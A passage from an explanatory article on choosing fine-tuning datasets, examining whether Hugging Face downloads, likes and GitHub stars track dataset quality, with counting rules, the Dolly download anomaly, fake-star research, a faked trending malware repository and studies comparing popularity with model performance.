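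Some versions of this test need less compute. A user who has narrowed the choice to two datasets needs only two training runs, and can reuse published results for the other datasets if the base model is the same. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a system that predicts the result of full training from measurements of the dataset and signals from the first stage of training. Extending an early training curve is unreliable, according to the paper, because some gains appear late and progress can reverse.

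Training on a sample is the simplest way to save compute. In the TuluTalk study, Tülu 3 came last of the three datasets on both models, whether they were trained on about a tenth of the data or all of it. But SmolTalk beat TuluTalk on both models with the samples and lost to it on both with the full datasets. A sample can rule out a clearly weaker dataset, but a lead of a few tenths of a point isn't a good reason to choose one over another.

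## Whether downloads, likes and stars track quality

Testing a dataset by training a model on it takes hours on expensive processors, whereas its download count is shown beside its name. The count would be a useful shortcut if people tended to choose good datasets and it reflected their choices accurately. However, it misrepresents those choices in several ways.

### How Hugging Face counts dataset downloads

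One dataset can consist of hundreds of files, so Hugging Face doesn't count each file separately. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download. The hub's servers count both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about it, so software can apparently add a download without transferring any records.

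A machine that fetches a dataset continually can add one download every five minutes, or 288 a day and 8,640 in 30 days. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are not deduplicated by user, so the totals include these repeats. An organisation can pay extra for access logs that would let it estimate how many different people fetched its own datasets, but someone choosing a dataset can't see those logs.

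The rule can also undercount use. If a hundred students load a dataset through one university address in the same five minutes, they count as one download. A company that saves a copy and trains on it for a year also counts as one.

Before September 2024, the hub counted every call to `load_dataset`, the loading command in its Python library, as a download, except calls by its own automated tests on GitHub. A program that reloaded a dataset once a second could add about 2.6 million downloads in 30 days. The hub did not count files fetched through a browser or a tool such as wget. Because the counting method changed in September 2024, counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

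Users have also reported download counts that look like counting errors. In 2021 the owner of the MathBERT model asked in the forum thread *Spikes on downloads of my model on the huggingface hub* about a jump from just over 100 monthly downloads to 31,370. In *Report*, the user llama-anon questioned a figure of 758 million downloads in a month for one model, almost 300 a second. A later thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, lists similar complaints, including one about a 2025 bug that Hugging Face staff reportedly acknowledged. Most of these cases involve models, which have different counting rules from datasets.

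### What likes and stars measure

A like is a click by someone with a Hugging Face account. Likes accumulate over a dataset's lifetime, while the download figure in the listings covers about a month. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which compares ways of choosing a model, notes that people may like a model for its documentation, speed or novelty as well as its accuracy.

GitHub stars are similar to likes, and people also use them as bookmarks. A star applies to a whole repository, which may contain a dataset, the code that generated it and a training script. Someone who starred Stanford's Alpaca repository may have wanted any of these.

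Likes and downloads can rank the same datasets very differently. These figures come from a Hugging Face listing saved in April 2025:

| Dataset | Monthly downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-100 (translated sentences) | 146,000 | 185 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news text) | 24,000 | 142 |
| Dolly | 17,500 | 807 |
| Aya (multilingual instructions) | 560 | 302 |
| Argilla's multilingual version of Dolly | 349 | 52 |

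OPUS-100 had about 260 times as many downloads as Aya but fewer likes. A plausible reason is that automated jobs load established research datasets repeatedly, while people give likes to releases that interest them.

A dataset can have more likes than downloads. At one point in 2026, Fable-5-traces ranked first of 1,059,710 datasets in Hugging Face's default "trending" order, with 220 likes and 41 downloads. Unless the download count was out of date, most people who liked it had not downloaded it. Some may have read a few records in the hub's built-in viewer.

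### Dolly's ten million downloads

Dolly had 10.1 million monthly downloads in September 2023, or nearly four a second, while Alpaca had 100,000 and ShareGPT had fewer than 1,000. There seems to be no published explanation for Dolly's figure.

Alpaca came out a few weeks before Dolly but had a hundredth of the downloads, so age explains little of the difference. Tutorials that use Dolly as their example probably contributed, but human readers alone are unlikely to account for the total. If 100,000 people had each run a tutorial ten times that month, they would have added only one million downloads.

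Automated jobs are the most likely explanation. Developers often have software test their code after every change, and a small dataset with simple fields suits such tests. The Dolly data file that Databricks hosts is only 13.1 megabytes. Under the old rule, four machines that each reloaded it once a second would have produced all 10.1 million downloads. Under the current rule, the same total would take at least 1,171 addresses fetching it around the clock. Lambert and Brand (2026) write in *The ATOM Report* that automated pipelines, bots and repeated fetches also inflate download totals for models, especially small ones.

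Copies spread a dataset's downloads over several pages. One copy of Databricks' Dolly dataset has 18 likes of its own and is labelled CC BY, which omits the original licence's share-alike condition. The training library Oumi includes a loader for an English version of Dolly that Argilla edited, so people who use that loader add to Argilla's download count. ShareGPT's very low download count may have similar causes, since it missed downloads of other copies and files that people fetched by hand.

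By April 2025, Dolly's monthly download count had fallen by 99.8%, to the 17,500 in the table above, although its records had hardly changed. Interest in the two-year-old dataset had presumably faded, and the new counting rule had taken effect.

### Downloads as legal precedent

Some of the practitioners Mahari and colleagues consulted treat wide adoption as a reason to accept more legal risk. A company's lawyers may reason that if thousands of developers already use a dataset and nobody has sued, the company faces little risk in using it too.

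This is a prediction about lawsuits, and it has some merit, since an owner who has ignored a dataset for years may well keep ignoring it. But other people's unlicensed use doesn't give anyone permission, and an owner who does sue will probably choose a defendant with money. Wide use didn't protect Books3, the pirated collection described earlier, from a forced withdrawal.

Download counts are also poor evidence of adoption, which the argument relies on. They don't show whether the downloaders were companies, students or test scripts, or whether anyone released a product trained on the data. A lawyer who treated Dolly's 10.1 million downloads as a count of adopters would have been badly misled. A list of named companies that publicly report training on the dataset would be better evidence.

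### What popular repositories have in common

The largest recent study of popularity on Hugging Face, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers models. The researchers collected the records of about 2.67 million public models in February 2026, then removed recent uploads, very small repositories and any model with fewer than two likes. Among the 66,909 models left, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was 0.36, so the two counts are related but far from interchangeable. The likes filter alone removed about 900,000 models, and including them might change the correlation.

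The researchers then ranked models by downloads and by likes, and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80% in each ranking. Popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 by downloads, and 483 against 240 by likes. Their cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

Given a random pair of models, one popular and one unpopular, a classifier trained on 26 such features ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. Card length was the most useful feature for both. The results barely changed when the researchers removed the 670 most downloaded models, so a few extreme counts don't explain them.

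Wu and colleagues measured popularity but didn't test how well the models worked. They also don't claim that longer cards make models more popular. A well-known laboratory may attract downloads because of its name and also have staff to write documentation, and users of a popular model may ask for improvements to its card.

Yang and colleagues found that the most downloaded datasets had much fuller cards, and the 2025 studies described earlier also found weak correlations between popularity and documentation. A full card is useful, but its claims may be wrong. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, a study of popular models, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) found that about 88% of authors overstated their model's performance on its card.

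### Faked counts

People can buy GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
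- **Accounts that act together.** At least 50 accounts star the same group of ten or more repositories, and each repository gets at least 25 of those stars within 30 days.

The search flagged six million stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories probably hadn't bought stars, because sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of the all-time total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars, or about 1.2% of all stars in the period.

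Researchers tested the method for detecting fake stars indirectly because they couldn't confirm that any particular star was fake. The method found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. It also flagged repositories that were far more likely to have been deleted from GitHub: 90% were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of the flagged repositories were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Of those still online that the researchers classified, about 17% were AI and language-model projects, the largest group after spam and phishing. Many of these were code for academic papers or start-up products. The study doesn't report on datasets separately, but open datasets often have GitHub repositories of this kind.

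Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. The same increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month. People who buy stars may still impress an investor or employer who looks only at the total.

Hugging Face's counts can be faked too. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on the hub's list of trending models. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the uploader had imitated a real OpenAI release, copied its model card almost word for word, and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18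 hours. The names of 657 accounts that liked it followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

The repository's card was detailed and its counts were high, so a user who relied on either would have trusted it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

No comparable case involving a dataset seems to be on record. The five-minute rule makes faking dataset downloads somewhat harder, since one address can add only 216 in 18 hours. Reaching 244,000 in that time would take about 1,130 addresses, which someone could get by renting them in bulk or controlling a network of hijacked computers.

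### Whether popular models perform better

No study seems to have correlated the popularity of fine-tuning datasets with the results of training on them. The closest evidence comes from two studies of models, which at first appear to disagree.

Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which means classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. They used tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and sorted the test examples by difficulty. The rank correlation between downloads and accuracy was positive but never above 0.27. When they fine-tuned every model on the same training data before testing, the correlation became slightly negative in five of seven comparisons.

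The choice of models probably weakened these correlations. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so the order of the other 400 depended on only a few downloads each. One of the study's examples, german-sentiment-bert, ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets. Those tweets are in English, so the model's users may still have chosen well for their own purpose.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 fine-tuned versions of four base models on a broad set of 2,500 questions. The official releases dominate downloads in these families. The table compares the best official release in each family with a random choice and with the best model the researchers found:

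| Family | Random choice | Best official release | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

In every model family, the researchers found rarely downloaded models that beat the official ones. On school mathematics problems, one obscure Llama version scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the official release. More than 90% of these "hidden gems" had no documentation of their particular strengths, so users could not easily find them.

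The first two columns support popularity as a guide to quality. Choosing the official release instead of a random model gained between 11 and 18 points, because most uploads were poor or broken. Choosing the best model instead of the official release gained less than four more points, except in the Mistral family. Even those small gains may be overestimates, since the top scorer among hundreds of models is usually there partly by luck, and a model can score well because its maker trained it on the test questions.

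The two studies are compatible if popularity helps people avoid the worst uploads but does little to help them pick the best of the well-known ones. Datasets might follow the same pattern, but a model family has an official release from a company that spent heavily on it, and instruction datasets have no such default.

### What audits of popular datasets can't settle

Previous sections described wrong licence labels, disputed preference judgements in HH-RLHF and benchmark questions in prominent mathematics datasets. These findings show that popular datasets can be seriously flawed, but not whether they are better or worse than obscure ones, because the auditors mostly chose to examine popular ones.

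Suppose such an audit finds test questions in 20% of popular datasets. Popularity would be a good sign if the rate among obscure datasets were 50% and a bad sign if it were 5%, but the audit can't show which is true.

Popular datasets could be contaminated either less or more often than obscure ones. An obscure dataset may be an unfinished experiment that nobody checked. But developers may also download a dataset because models trained on it score well, and leaked test questions raise scores.

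Published training results don't settle whether downloads track quality. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning ten base models on a thousand examples from each of ten datasets. Alpaca and UltraChat (a large set of model-written conversations) generally improved results, while FLAN made most of them worse. In the September 2023 counts by Mahari and colleagues, FLAN had 19,000 monthly downloads, fewer than Alpaca but more than UltraChat, which had 2,000. Three datasets are far too few for a conclusion, and each one's effect varied a good deal between base models.

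#### The missing test

The method for a proper test already exists. The benchmark that Liang and colleagues used to compare dataset scores with training results accepts any score, so researchers could enter a download or like count as one more. A convincing study would need these steps:

1. Choose fine-tuning datasets at random from several bands of popularity, including the lowest. Treat copies of the same dataset as one.
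2. Record downloads and likes before training anything, so that publicity about the results can't affect them.
3. Fine-tune at least two base models on each dataset, with the same number of examples and more than one random seed.
4. Test the models on newly written questions, so that leaked benchmarks don't help.
5. Have people who don't know the counts read 100 random records from each dataset for errors.
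6. Compare popularity with both results among datasets of similar age and subject, since newer datasets tend to have stronger teacher models and less time to collect likes.

If the true correlation were 0.25, about as high as the best figure for sentiment models, a study would need roughly 125 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is realistic, since *OpenDataArena* has already tested more than 120. Comparing its published results with current download counts would take an afternoon, but would leave out obscure datasets, where popularity may be most informative.

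### The case for popularity

Downloads are evidence of use. Lambert and Brand compared model downloads with other data, such as the amount of text that models process on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In both measures, Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025, and they report that all their usage data correlates strongly with downloads. The measures match less closely for individual model developers. Alibaba's Qwen models lead by far in downloads, largely because of their small versions, while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter.

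Use can improve a dataset because more users find more faults. If each person who reads part of a dataset has a 2% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 64% with 50 readers and 98% with 200. Volunteers began correcting Alpaca within weeks of its release, and Argilla's staff found UltraFeedback's scoring fault while building on it. Dolly's main page on the hub had 17 discussions and proposed changes in a saved copy, while the little-used duplicate had one.

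*DCA-Bench* (2024), a test of whether AI agents can find problems in datasets, depends on this kind of public checking. It uses real faults collected from user discussions on Kaggle and Hugging Face. The researchers accepted a fault if the dataset's owner or other users had confirmed it, and otherwise checked the files themselves. They could use only datasets with enough discussion, so they would miss a dataset that nobody discusses, however many faults it had.

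The argument depends on people reading the records, and automated downloads don't involve any reading. Readers also notice some faults much more easily than others. An empty answer is obvious, but a leaked test question looks like any other question, and readers can find a false licence label only by checking the source. Even after someone reports a fault, it may remain in the files and in every copy made before the correction.

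A popular dataset's main advantage may therefore be the public record its users leave. Before training on the dataset, a new user can read its discussion page, search for corrected versions and look up published results for similar base models. With an obscure dataset, the user must do most of that checking alone.
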